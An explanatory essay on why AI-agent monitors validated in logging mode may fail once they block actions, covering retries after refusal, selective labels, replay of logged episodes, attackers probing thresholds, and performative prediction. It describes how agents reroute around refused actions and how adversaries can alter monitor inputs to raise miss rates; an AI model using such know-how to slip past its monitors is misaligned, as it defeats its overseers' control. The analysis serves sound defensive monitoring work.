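# Why monitors validated in logging mode may fail once they start blocking

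## What a monitor's error rates measure, and what blocking changes

A monitor is a model or set of rules that scores a proposed action, message or transaction for risk. Card issuers run monitors on payments, email providers run them on incoming mail, and companies that deploy AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software) run them on what the agents are about to do. To block an action, an operator also needs a threshold, the score above which the monitor flags the action, and a gate, the rule that turns the score into a decision to allow or block.

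The same monitor can run in two modes. In logging mode (also called shadow, silent, passive or report-only mode), it records its verdicts but every action goes ahead. In blocking mode, it prevents flagged actions from taking effect. Teams often start with logging, measure how often the monitor is wrong, and switch to blocking once the error rates look tolerable. This assumes that error rates measured in logging mode will hold in blocking mode.

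*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for assessing changes to deployed agents, distinguishes a stopping gate, which ends the episode (the agent's complete run on a task) at the first flagged action, from a retry gate, which refuses that action and lets the agent try again. Its toy case has four actions with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and a threshold of 0.94. In logging mode, all four actions run. A stopping gate ends the episode at the third action, so the fourth never happens. A retry gate refuses the third action and the agent then does something else, but the log doesn't show what. The agent chose the recorded fourth action after the third had gone through, so that choice is a poor guide to what it would do after a refusal.

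### Why teams log first

The practice is older than AI agents. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), from the US standards agency NIST, describes network sensors with a simulation mode that suppresses every preventive action and records when one would have occurred. The guide advises administrators to start with a few sensors and with prevention off, because a new deployment is likely to produce many false alarms until administrators tune it.

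Amazon Web Services (AWS) now offers much the same for AI agents. Its *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a routine for the gateway that handles an agent's requests to outside tools: run the policy on real traffic for days or weeks, label a sample of requests by hand, calculate the error rates at each possible threshold, pick one, and start enforcing the policy. The gateway also counts "decision flips", requests on which the policy would have changed the outcome, and AWS treats a sustained zero as a sign that enforcement will not block current traffic. That inference is sound, because a policy that refuses nothing gives an agent nothing to react to. But when the count is above zero, the log shows only which requests the policy would have refused, not what would have happened afterward.

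Logging does catch real mistakes in a monitor. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, built an automated observer for a live AI-agent system to find internal errors that had turned into fluent, plausible output. Its fixed rules raised no false alarms in four offline test cases, but the first production run in shadow mode revealed a systematic false positive. Wu fixed it before the verdicts had any effect, and the 26-day shadow window that followed was clean. Wu then switched the observer to enforcing mode, which in this system meant that its verdicts fed into quality scores and could page a person. It flagged nothing over 12 observed days. Wu reported its precision as undefined, since there were no flags to divide by, and declined to count the lack of flags as success.

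### The rates and their denominators

Suppose a monitor in logging mode reviews 100,000 actions by an agent, of which 200 are dangerous. The base rate, the share of all actions that are dangerous, is 0.2%. The monitor flags 499 of the 99,800 harmless actions, so its false-positive rate is 0.5%. It flags 180 of the 200 dangerous ones, so its catch rate, or recall, is 90% and its miss rate is 10%. Of the 679 flags, 180 are correct, so precision, the share of flagged actions that are dangerous, is 26.5%. Nearly three in four flags are false, even though the monitor flags only one in 200 harmless actions.

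The false-positive rate is measured only on harmless actions and the catch rate only on dangerous ones. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language-model monitors, scores them on both, using the miss rate in place of the catch rate. Precision is measured on harmless and dangerous actions together, so it depends heavily on the base rate. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated this for a small computer installation with a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even with perfect detection, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 gives a precision of only about two thirds. At one in 1,000, precision is about 2%, and Axelsson argued that nobody would bother to respond to an alarm at that level.

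Benchmarks can report far higher precision than that simply because they assume more misbehaviour. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that must predict misbehaviour before it happens, reports precision at a base rate of 8%. That base rate comes from the rate of malicious user queries, which the paper describes as only a proxy for how often models misbehave. At 8%, the invented monitor would have a precision of 94%, with the same false-positive and catch rates that give 26.5% above.

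An error rate also depends on what you count. DARPA, the US defence research agency, once set intrusion detectors a false-alarm target of 0.1%, and McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, replied that it was up to the agency to specify "0.1% of what". Axelsson's 20 records came from two intrusions, with ten records each, so a detector that flags one record from each intrusion catches 10% of the records and 100% of the intrusions.

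Rates for AI agents can be calculated per action, counting every command the agent proposes, or per episode, counting whole runs. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, uses per-episode rates, so each run counts at most once in a given rate, however many tool calls it contains. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives a formula for converting per-action rates into a per-episode probability. If each of H actions is dangerous with probability q, and the monitor misses a share β of dangerous actions, the chance that at least one dangerous action gets through is 1 − (1 − qβ)^H. The formula assumes that the actions are independent and that blocking doesn't affect what the agent proposes next.

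If the invented 100,000 actions are divided into 2,000 episodes of 50, the formula gives 1 − (1 − 0.002 × 0.1)^50, so about 1% of episodes contain a missed dangerous action. For false flags, the same arithmetic gives 1 − 0.995^50, so about 22% of entirely harmless episodes would contain at least one, and a stopping gate would end each of those episodes. In practice false flags probably cluster, because an agent that has set off the monitor with one command tends to run others like it. The real share would therefore be lower, but still far above the per-action rate of 0.5%.

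A rate per intended harm counts each harm that the agent, or the person behind it, was trying to cause once, however many attempts it takes. Suppose an attacker fails twice and gets through on the third try. The monitor has caught two of the three attempts, but the gate has prevented none of the harm. The difference between counting attempts and counting harms hardly matters in logging mode, where flagged actions still go through and nobody needs to retry, but it starts to matter once the gate blocks an action.

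### The same monitor with blocking switched on

Suppose the invented monitor now has a retry gate behind it, with the same threshold, and the agent retries each of the 499 falsely blocked actions once. A retry tends to resemble the flagged action, so suppose the monitor flags 60% of these retries, compared with 0.5% of harmless actions in general. That adds 299 false flags to the original 499, for a total of 798 on 100,299 harmless attempts. The false-positive rate per attempt rises from 0.5% to about 0.8%.

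Among the dangerous actions, suppose the agent gives up on half of the 180 that were blocked and retries the other 90 in another form. If the monitor catches 70% of the retries, it stops 63 and misses 27. With the 20 it missed the first time, 47 of the 200 intended harms go ahead. The gate has prevented 76.5% of them, compared with the 90% expected from the logging figures.

| Invented figures | Logging mode | Blocking mode |
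|---|---|---|
| Harmless attempts, and how many the monitor flags | 99,800; 499 | 100,299; 798 |
| False-positive rate per attempt | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Dangerous attempts, and how many the monitor flags | 200; 180 | 290; 243 |
| Catch rate per attempt | 90% | 83.8% |
| Base rate | 0.2% | 0.29% |
| Precision | 26.5% | 23.3% |
| Intended harms prevented | 90% (implied) | 76.5% |
| Harmless actions the agent never completes | 0.5% (implied) | 0.3% |

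The last row changes in the opposite direction. About 200 of the 499 falsely blocked actions succeed on the second try, so the gate ultimately denies 299 harmless actions, fewer than the log would lead an operator to expect. A team that tracks the false-positive rate per attempt would see that rate rise and conclude that blocking had made things worse for users, while a team that tracks unfinished work would find blocking less disruptive than forecast.

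The retry rates are made up, and the size of the gap depends on them. If nobody retried a dangerous action, the 90% would hold exactly.

Ray defines false-alarm and miss rates as probabilities under a particular distribution of histories and actions, so they are averages over whatever reaches the monitor. The monitor itself has not changed, but blocking has added 589 retries to the actions it receives, and those retries are much harder to classify than the average action.

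### Four causes of a gap

Logging figures can go wrong for four reasons, one of which is retries. It helps to distinguish them because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

When a gate blocks a command, nobody sees whether the command would have done harm. Statisticians call the general problem selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem*, published by Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017, illustrates it with bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. The problem was recognized earlier in medicine. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites work from 1983 on verification bias, which arises when a non-random subset of patients receives the definitive test for a diagnosis.

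This can easily happen by accident. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports an experiment on whether coding agents respect written rules. Two of its conditions were meant to run both with and without a gate, but the script ran them only with the gate on. The records therefore show how often an agent tried to cross a boundary and was blocked, but not how often it would have succeeded without the gate.

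Missing outcomes take away the operator's means of checking the monitor's error rates, though the true rates stay the same. This most directly affects estimates of precision and the false-positive rate, because both depend on knowing which flags were right. A person can still judge a blocked command by reading it, which will often settle the blatant cases. Switching to blocking can make even that harder. Cloudflare's *log mode vs production mode*, which documents a filter placed in front of AI applications, lists full logging of users' prompts in log mode but only request metadata in production mode.

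Another cause is that the agent acts after a refusal, a situation absent from the log. This accounts for all 589 retries in the invented example. It doesn't require ill will or knowledge of the monitor. An agent with a job to finish treats the error message like any other: it tries a variant, splits the command in two, looks for another route, asks the user, or gives up. The agents in Zhao and colleagues' experiments were not trying to evade oversight, but the logs of runs without blocking were still not enough to determine how much harm would occur under a retry gate.

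Agents and users may also change their behavior before the gate has refused anything, because they know it exists. When Zhao and colleagues mentioned the gate in the agent's prompt, the agent abandoned tasks more often than expected from the logs of unannounced runs. Error rates could rise or fall, since people and agents who know of a gate might attempt fewer dangerous things or might disguise them better. Unlike the other causes, this one alters actions the gate never touches, including those at the start of an episode.

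Finally, attackers learn from what the monitor blocks. They can't do this in logging mode, because flagged and unflagged actions look the same from outside. In blocking mode, they can learn a little from each refusal about where the threshold lies. Agents also react to refusals, but they retry within the same episode, whereas an attacker can use the lesson in the next attempt and share it with other people. A team that measures its monitor during the first week of blocking will therefore see most of the agents' retrying but little of the attackers' learning.

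*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a formal model to show why hidden outcomes and changed behaviour are different problems. In the model, a decision-maker publishes a rule, and the population's response to it affects which cases turn up. Researchers call this performative prediction, meaning prediction whose use changes the data it is later judged on. The decision-maker then learns the outcome only for the cases that the rule accepts. An operator who let a few flagged actions through at random would recover some of the missing outcomes, but would learn nothing from those actions about how an agent behaves when refused.

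### What blocking leaves alone

A monitor gives the same input the same score in either mode. If a malicious command scored below the threshold in logging mode, it will also score below it in blocking mode and go through. Logs are therefore good evidence of how the monitor will score particular inputs, but weaker evidence of which inputs will arrive once it starts blocking.

"Identical" has to cover everything the monitor reads, though, and many monitors read the history of the episode as well as the latest command. A history that contains a refusal is a new input. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether an agent has ever made an unapproved request. After one such request, it reports a violation permanently, which is correct for an audit because blocking the request does not undo the attempt. A gate that followed that verdict would refuse every later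 request, harmless or not. A gate meant to let the agent carry on must check whether the current request is permissible. Resetting the monitor after each refusal does not always solve the problem, because it can also erase approvals and revocations that still matter.

The software that runs the monitor has to stay the same as well. Zhao and colleagues observe that a language model's output can vary with batching (processing several requests together) and with the server process. If a team scores its logs in bulk overnight, then uses the same model to score inputs one at a time while an agent waits, the same text may get slightly different scores. The team can easily check this by saving some inputs from the logging period and scoring them again on the live system. Because the inputs are identical, any difference comes from the software rather than from a change in the agents' behavior.

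## What recorded episodes can and cannot predict about a gate

Whether logging-mode figures carry over to blocking mode depends mostly on whether the gate changes what the agent proposes. Two 2026 papers analyze this mathematically. Ray compares cases where an agent's proposals depend on the gate with cases where they don't. Zhao and colleagues determine for each logged episode whether it still gives the correct result under a new gate.

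### When the gate has no effect on what the agent proposes

Ray starts with a single decision, in which an agent proposes an action and the gate has some information about it, such as the monitor's score. If the gate doesn't affect how often dangerous actions turn up or the scores they get, the operator only has to choose how to balance two kinds of error. A lower threshold misses fewer dangerous actions but blocks more harmless ones. Each miss rate has a lowest achievable false-positive rate, and plotting one against the other gives a version of the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

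In this setting, an operator can estimate the curve from a labelled log, pick a point on it, and expect the gate to perform at about that point. Ray uses Neyman and Pearson's 1933 result to show that no gate with the same information can beat the curve. The best gate blocks an action when the information is sufficiently more likely to come from a dangerous action than from a harmless one. A threshold on the score does this if higher scores always go with higher likelihood ratios. Adding information, such as the history of the episode, can improve the curve and never makes it worse.

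The same goes for whole episodes, if each action is independently dangerous with the same probability and the gate applies the same test every time. Suppose 1% of actions are dangerous (q), episodes have 20 actions (H), and the operator will accept a missed dangerous action in 1% of episodes. Solving 1 − (1 − qβ)^H = 0.01 for β gives a miss rate of about 5%, and the ROC curve then gives the false-positive rate that comes with it.

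Ray also gives a guarantee that doesn't require independence. The operator sets the threshold on a sample of labelled dangerous actions so that the expected miss rate is at most δ/H, and the chance of harm in an episode is then at most δ. The sample has to be representative of the dangerous actions the gate will face. If δ is 5% and an episode has 50 actions (H = 50), the permitted miss rate is 0.1%. Ray's calibration method can't certify a rate that low with fewer than 999 dangerous examples, even if the monitor catches all of them, so an operator with a smaller sample would have to block everything. Calibrating on whole episodes avoids dividing by H, but then the recorded episodes have to be representative of later ones.

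### Two systems with the same log

If blocking changes what the agent proposes, the ROC curve and the log together may not be enough to predict how a gate will perform. Ray proves this with two systems, A and B, in which the agent proposes two actions.

In both systems, the first action is dangerous with probability q. The monitor gives every action the same score, so it cannot distinguish dangerous actions from harmless ones in either system. If the gate allows the first action, the second is harmless in both. Logging mode lets every action go ahead, so both systems produce the same kind of log, in which some first actions are dangerous and second actions never are.

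The systems differ only after a block. If the gate blocks the first action, the second action in system A is still harmless, but the agent in system B proposes something new, which is dangerous with probability p.

If the operator wants no harm at all, the gate has to block the first action in both systems, because the monitor can't distinguish dangerous actions from harmless ones. In A, that is enough, and the expected number of harmless actions blocked is 1 − q. In B, the gate has to block the second action too, and the expected number is (1 − q) + (1 − p). With q = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the expected numbers are 0.9 in A and 1.4 in B.

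A wrong guess can be worse than having no gate. An operator who mistook B for A would block the first action and allow the second, because no second action in the log was dangerous. Half of the episodes would then end in harm, compared with 10% in logging mode.

No analysis of the log can tell the two systems apart, because A and B produce logs with exactly the same distribution. Any analysis will therefore give the same answers for both, with the same frequencies. The right answers are 0.9 and 1.4, so the analysis will be off by at least 0.25 on average in at least one of the systems. Collecting more episodes doesn't help, because they come from the same distribution. Ray states formally that no method limited to unblocked episodes and monitor scores can identify the cost of a safe gate across any class of systems that includes both A and B.

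The example is extreme, with a useless monitor and an operator who tolerates no harm. I don't think the result depends much on those extremes, though, because it arises from the log having no information about what happens after a block.

The result holds only if the operator can't rule out either system. An operator who knew that the agent always gives up after a refusal could rule out B, but would have to have learned this by watching agents that a gate had refused. The difference between A and B also disappears under a stopping gate, because a block ends the episode before the second action.

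### The price of what happens next

Ray also works out what the best gate would do if the operator did know how the agent responds to a block. At each step, the gate should block if

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ

Here p is the probability that the proposed action is dangerous, given everything seen so far, λ is the weight the operator gives to harm, and w is the penalty for blocking a harmless action. The left side is the expected benefit of blocking this one action. The continuation term, Γ, is the expected future loss after blocking minus the expected future loss after allowing, where loss includes both later harm and later false blocks.

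If Γ is zero, blocking has no consequences beyond the current action, and the rule reduces to an ordinary threshold. With λ = 100 and w = 1, the gate should block any action with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If a refusal tends to send the agent looking for riskier routes, Γ is positive and the threshold rises, to about 6% at Γ = 5. If a refusal tends to make the agent more careful, Γ is negative and the threshold falls below 1%.

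The operator can estimate p from a logging-mode record and can choose λ and w. But half of Γ measures how bad the outcomes are after a block, and the operator can't estimate that from the log because it contains no blocks.

The form of the gate can matter as well as its threshold. Ray calculated the lowest achievable cost in a fully specified two-step model with retries, allowing harm in 5% of episodes. The cost was 1.137 for gates with one fixed threshold, 0.863 for gates that could also use the agent's current step, and 0.551 for gates that could use the whole history. An operator who takes a single threshold from the logging-mode ROC curve may therefore be using the wrong kind of rule, even if no other single threshold would do better. These figures come from an invented model, so they show that the penalty can be large but don't measure it for real agents.

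### Sorting the recorded episodes

Zhao and colleagues ask a more practical question about how much a particular log can predict about a particular new gate. They replay each recorded episode, applying the new gate's rule to the recorded scores until the first step at which the new gate would have acted differently. In a log where every action ran, that step is the first action with a score above the new threshold.

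An episode *agrees* if it never reaches such a step. It is *stopped* if the new gate would have ended it there, and *continuing* if the new gate would have done something else and let the agent carry on. The probability of harm under the new gate is then the sum of three terms:

P_new(harm) = P_log(harm, agree) + E_log[b × 1(stop)] + P_new(harm, continue)

The first term is the share of recorded episodes that agree and include harm, which the operator can count. In the second term, 1(stop) is one for stopped episodes and zero otherwise, and b is the probability of harm the operator assigns to an episode that ends at that point. The third term is a probability under the new gate, which the operator can't get from the log except in special cases. The same split works for task failures or costs in place of harm.

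In an invented log of 1,000 episodes, 800 have no score above the threshold, and 10 of those include harm. The other 200 contain a flagged action, and in 30 of them the harm happened before the flag. A stopping gate would leave 40 harmful episodes, or 4%. Under a retry gate, those 40 would still be harmful, but the outcome of the other 170 flagged episodes is unknown, so the harm rate could be anywhere from 4% to 21%. It would be 4% if the agent gave up after every refusal, and 21% if it went on to do harm after every refusal. The log doesn't rule out either case, which is the same problem Ray has with A and B.

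Replay depends on three main assumptions:

- Nothing else changes. The model, the tools, the users and the software that runs them all behave as they did in the log. A supplier that updates a model without changing its name breaks this assumption.
- The agent does not anticipate the gate. Nothing apart from the gate itself can depend on which gate the operator has installed. Announcing the gate in the agent's prompt breaks this one.
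- The operator declares the value of a stop. No episode in the log ends with a stop, so the operator has to decide what a stopped episode counts as.

The operator also has to know both gates' rules, and each rule must always give the same decision for the same recorded input.

This works because the probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. Those probabilities are the same under both gates until the gates first differ, so the log contains the right proportion of episodes that reach each point of difference. If the gates never differ during an episode, its recorded outcome holds under both. If an episode is stopped, the operator doesn't need to predict anything after the stop.

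*Sample Efficient Policy Search for Optimal Stopping Domains* (2017) uses recorded episodes to compare stopping rules in problems where the only decision is when to stop. A recording that runs to the end provides one result for every possible stopping rule, so a single set of recordings can test all of them. One logging-mode dataset can therefore test every threshold of a monitor's stopping gate. The threshold that scores best on the recordings will tend to look better than it is, so the operator needs enough episodes to estimate all the candidates accurately. The paper derives a sufficient number for its own setting.

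### When the harm happened, and what a stop is worth

To show whether a gate would have prevented harm, a log must record which action caused it. In the four-action example from Zhao and colleagues, a stopping gate would end the episode at the third action. This would be too late if the second action did the harm, but it would prevent harm done by the fourth. A log that records only the four scores and the fact that harm occurred somewhere in the episode would look identical in both cases, so it can't be used to determine whether the episode would still be harmful under the new gate.

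If every harmful episode in a log had this form, the gate might prevent all of the harm or none of it, and a million more such records would not show which. Zhao and colleagues prove that a log determines the agreeing and stopped terms exactly when any two episodes that look the same in the log also contribute the same amount to those terms. In their sandbox, leaving out the timing of harm raised the harm ceiling they could certify by up to 2.5 times.

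The operator can sometimes reconstruct the timing later, if the log keeps the actions and a fixed program can check each one for harm. The log can also omit the scores if rerunning the monitor reproduces them exactly. The operator never needs to log the gate's decisions, because the scores and the rule determine them.

In the version with harm at the fourth action, the monitor did badly on individual actions, flagging a harmless one and giving the harmful one a score of only 0.30. A stopping gate would still have prevented the harm, because the false alarm would have ended the episode first. A stopping gate can therefore prevent more harm than the monitor's catch rate suggests, and replaying whole episodes will reveal this.

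When scoring a stopped episode, Zhao and colleagues count the task as failed, include any harm already done, and assume no later harm. That last assumption could easily be wrong, because a user whose agent has stopped may restart it or finish the job by hand, and the harm may happen then. In one of their logs, the gate would have stopped 372 of 1,000 episodes before any harm, and the replayed harm rate was 3.9%. If each of those stopped episodes later led to harm with probability p, the rate would be 0.039 + 0.372p. The rate would stay below 10% only if p were under about 16%, and the log contains no evidence about p.

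### Why a refusal defeats replay

When a retry gate blocks an action, the agent makes its next choice after a refusal instead of a success. Statistical methods can reweight logged data to estimate what a different policy would do, but only if the new situation occurs at least occasionally in the log. The log contains no refusals, so these methods cannot estimate what the agent would do after one.

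Logs contain many ordinary errors, such as "permission denied", and an operator might use the agent's responses to these to predict how it would respond to a gate's block. That could be a reasonable guess, but as Zhao and colleagues note, grouping different messages together works only if the agent's response doesn't depend on the differences between them, and the operator can't confirm that from the logs.

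Other shortcuts also make assumptions about how the agent responds to a refusal. Treating every refusal as a stop assumes that the agent gives up. Deleting the refused action and keeping the rest of the recording assumes that the agent would carry on as if the action had gone through. Zhao and colleagues tried both methods, and neither accurately predicted the harm rates they measured with live gates. They got closer by restarting the agent from states saved at the point of refusal, but this requires collecting new data.

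*OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers, tests the same guardrail (a monitor combined with a gate) on prepared examples and during live tasks. On the prepared examples, it scores only whether the guardrail labels a single action correctly. During live tasks, a blocked agent receives a short explanation and proposes another action from the same state, with at most two retries.

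Suppose such a guardrail misses 10% of dangerous proposals in the single-action test. If an agent kept proposing dangerous actions and the misses were independent, the chance that at least one of three proposals got through would be 27%. But the single-action score doesn't determine the real figure. It could be lower, because a guardrail that caught the first proposal will probably catch a similar one, and because the explanation may steer the agent toward something safe. It could also be higher if the explanation helps the agent find a wording that the guardrail misses.

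Recorded episodes predict less about a retry gate as the episodes get longer. Each extra action is another chance for the new gate to differ from the log, so the share of episodes in which they fully agree can only stay the same or fall. If 1% of the episodes still in agreement diverge at each step, about 37% will agree after 100 steps, and the outcomes of the other 63% will depend on how the agent responds to refusals. Stopping gates don't have this problem, because replay also determines the outcomes of the episodes they stop.

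### From a strict gate to a looser one

Replay also works only for thresholds stricter than the one in force when the episodes were recorded. An operator who has blocked every action scoring above 0.80 for a year may want to know what would happen if the threshold were raised to 0.94. For actions that scored between the two, the log shows that the gate blocked them, but not what effect they would have had or what the agent would have tried next.

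Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a gate that blocks every proposal and a replacement that allows every proposal. Whether a proposal does damage depends on whether the system is working from out-of-date information, which the log doesn't record. The log would look the same whether the information was out of date 10% or 90% of the time, but the damage rate after the change would be 10% in one case and 90% in the other. Recording whether the information was out of date would solve the problem in this example, but in practice the operator would have to know in advance which facts will matter.

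One recommendation is to log under the most permissive gate that is safe, then replay the recorded episodes under stricter ones. Logging mode blocks nothing, so it provides the best data for choosing a stopping gate. But letting every action run is least feasible for the operators who face the most harm from dangerous ones.

A log from a retry gate can predict how a stopping gate with the same threshold would behave, because the two are identical until the first refusal, where the stopping gate ends the episode. The reverse doesn't hold, because a stopping gate's log has no retries.

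### Where logs are good enough

The case for relying on logs is strong when a gate only stops episodes and the agent doesn't know about the gate. The agent has no reason to behave differently before the stop, and it can't react afterward because it takes no further actions. Zhao and colleagues compared replay with live stopping gates in three settings, and the harm rates matched within the margin they had set in advance.

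Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) make the same argument in *SafeMCP* to justify how they compared guardrails on ToolEmu, a set of tasks in which a language model simulates the agent's tools. They ran the agent on all 144 tasks with no guardrail and then tested most of the guardrails on the recordings, because a stop-only guardrail "only terminates the same trajectory prefix". They tested two of the systems live because those can change what the agent does next, either by making it propose a different action or by removing tools.

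That division is right, but their scoring ignores when the harm occurs. Their safety rate is one minus the share of runs that were unsafe and went unflagged, so an unsafe run counts as safe if the guardrail flagged it at any point, even after the damage was done. The published formula therefore overstates the safety of guardrails that tend to react late, although the recordings could support an accurate figure.

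Even for a stopping gate, the raw error rates from logging mode may not carry over, although the replay results do. Suppose a monitor in logging mode reviews 100 harmless episodes of 50 actions each, and raises five false flags in each of 10 episodes and none in the others. Its false-positive rate is 50 in 5,000, or 1%. A stopping gate ends each of the 10 episodes at its first flag. If that flag comes at the 20th action on average, the agents attempt 4,700 actions in total and the monitor raises 10 false flags, for a rate of about 0.2%. The gate has cut short a tenth of the harmless episodes, but an operator might take the lower rate as a sign that the monitor had improved. Replay would have predicted both the lower rate and the share of episodes cut short.

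### Which assumption each cause breaks

Every action in logging-mode data ran, and the operator could see what it did, so a forecast made from that data isn't undermined by missing outcomes. After the switch to blocking, the log lacks the outcomes of blocked actions. The forecast requires a log that records whatever counts as harm, so the operator can't repeat it with the newer data.

An agent that acts after a refusal is in a situation the log doesn't cover, so its episode falls into the continuing group and, in Ray's terms, Γ may no longer be zero. This can happen even when nothing else changes and the agent doesn't anticipate the gate, as both assumptions require, because it is the same agent and had no warning. A stopping gate avoids this problem within an episode, but if users restart stopped agents, the same uncertainty returns through the declared value of a stop.

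The no-anticipation assumption fails if agents or users change their behavior because they know about the gate. This damages replay more than retries do, because it makes both the agreeing episodes and the forecasts for stopping gates unreliable. Leaving the gate out of the agent's prompt helps, but an agent that keeps notes between episodes could still learn about the gate from an earlier one.

Attackers who learn from refusals break the assumption that nothing else changes, which covers users as well as software. They also break Ray's requirement that the labelled dangerous actions be representative of later ones. Ray considers an attacker who knows the monitor's scoring function and threshold, and who can alter the text the monitor reads without altering the action. If such changes can raise the miss rate by at most η per action, the limit on harmful episodes rises from δ to δ + Hη. If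 δ is 5%, H is 50 actions and η is one percentage point, the limit rises to 55%. The operator can restore the original limit by calibrating to a stricter miss rate, but only if η is smaller than δ/H, which here is 0.1 percentage points. The operator would also need a proven upper bound on η, which a log of ordinary use doesn't provide.

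## Theory of prediction that changes its own data

When attackers raise a monitor's miss rate, this is one case of a more general problem, in which using a model changes the data it receives. Machine-learning researchers have a theory of this problem that helps show what an operator would need to know. Its examples mostly come from banks, schools and hospitals, but they have the same structure as a blocking monitor. In each case, a model learns from one set of data and someone acts on its predictions, which changes the next set of data.

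*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the theory its current form. A 2023 review by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner traces the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, found that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome varies smoothly with the forecast. For a share between 0 and 1, a forecast of 0 can't be too high and a forecast of 1 can't be too low, so under this condition some forecast must be exactly right. A blocking monitor can violate the condition, because it treats an action just above its threshold completely differently from one just below it.

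### A model and the data it produces

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution D. The risk of a model with parameters θ is its average loss on that data:

Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D

Z is a data point, made up of some features and an outcome, and ℓ is the penalty for the model's error on it. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ), the distribution that results when someone makes decisions with model θ. They call D(·) the distribution map. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

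PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A team in logging mode measures the ordinary risk, on data collected while the monitor blocks nothing. It wants to know the performative risk, which is the risk on the data that results once the monitor starts blocking.

*Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) retells one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples as a lending decision. In a version with invented numbers, a bank has two groups of applicants and predicts a repayment chance of 0.5 + θ for one and 0.5 − θ for the other. A higher predicted chance makes repayment more likely, so the true chances also depend on θ, at 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ.

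Before the bank uses a model, θ is zero and the true chances are 70% and 30%. The best model for that data has θ = 0.2. Once the bank uses it, the chances become 74% and 26%, so the bank retrains and gets θ = 0.24. The next two rounds give 0.248 and 0.2496, and θ settles at 0.25, where the predictions of 75% and 25% are exactly right. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable because it is the best model for the data it produces.

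The performatively optimal model, the one with the lowest performative risk, has θ = 1/3 instead. Its average squared error is 0.1833, compared with 0.1875 at θ = 0.25. At θ = 1/3 the bank predicts an 83% chance of repayment for the better group when the true chance is 77%. This overconfidence lowers the average error because it makes repayment more likely in one group and default more likely in the other, and outcomes are easier to predict when their probabilities are more extreme.

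Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to be good at prediction. A model can learn the current data well, or it can steer the data toward something easier to predict. If a gate made users so nervous that they asked only for trivial things, it would probably have a very low error rate even if its monitor was bad at recognizing danger. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can be calibrated on the data it produces, meaning that its predictions match the observed frequencies, and still have the highest possible performative risk.

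A team can easily check stability by retraining its monitor on current data and seeing whether the result is any better than the one it has. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that optimality is much harder to certify, because the team would have to know how every alternative monitor would perform on the data it would produce.

### When retraining settles down

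Retraining is the usual response when a deployed model gets worse. Whether it works depends on how much the data change when the model changes.

Perdomo and colleagues measure the reaction with the Wasserstein-1 distance, W, also known as the earth mover's distance. It is the smallest average distance by which you would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other. The distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

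W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖

where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the distance between the models' parameters. If ε is zero, the data don't react at all, and ordinary machine learning applies. In the lending example, ε is 0.2.

Their main theorem is that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here β limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change, and γ sets a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, five rounds remove about 97% of the distance. In the lending example, the distance shrinks from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002. Under similar conditions, every stable model is close to every optimal one, so retraining gives a nearly optimal result.

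Perdomo and colleagues show that each condition is necessary by constructing a case in which retraining fails to converge without it. They also give an example with no stable model, in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is above one half and 1 whenever it is below, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

That abstract example resembles an alarm. When the predicted risk is high, staff step in and prevent the harm. The team then retrains the model on data from this quiet period, the predicted risk falls, staff stop stepping in, and the harm returns.

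### How far old data can mislead

The same assumptions limit how wrong an estimate from old data can be. Suppose a team collected its data while model θ was in use and wants to know how a new model θ′ will perform. The error in its estimate is

Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) − Risk(θ′, D(θ))

Both terms use the same model and the same loss, so only the data differ. Suppose that moving a data point by a distance d changes its loss by at most L × d. The number L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. Turning the old data into the new data means moving the points by an average distance of W(D(θ), D(θ′)), so the average loss changes by at most L times that distance. Sensitivity limits the distance to ε × ‖θ′ − θ‖. Therefore

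|Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) − Risk(θ′, D(θ))| ≤ L × ε × ‖θ′ − θ‖

If L is 1, ε is 0.5 and the parameters change by 0.2, the estimate is off by at most 0.1, so a new model with a risk of 0.05 on the old data would have a risk of at most 0.15 in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an algorithm that uses such bounds to discard models without deploying them. It discards a model if the lowest risk the bound allows for it is still higher than the risk another model is known to achieve.

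The bound is a poor fit for the switch from logging to blocking. If an operator could apply it to a gate, it would be a good argument for making changes in small steps and collecting new data after each one.

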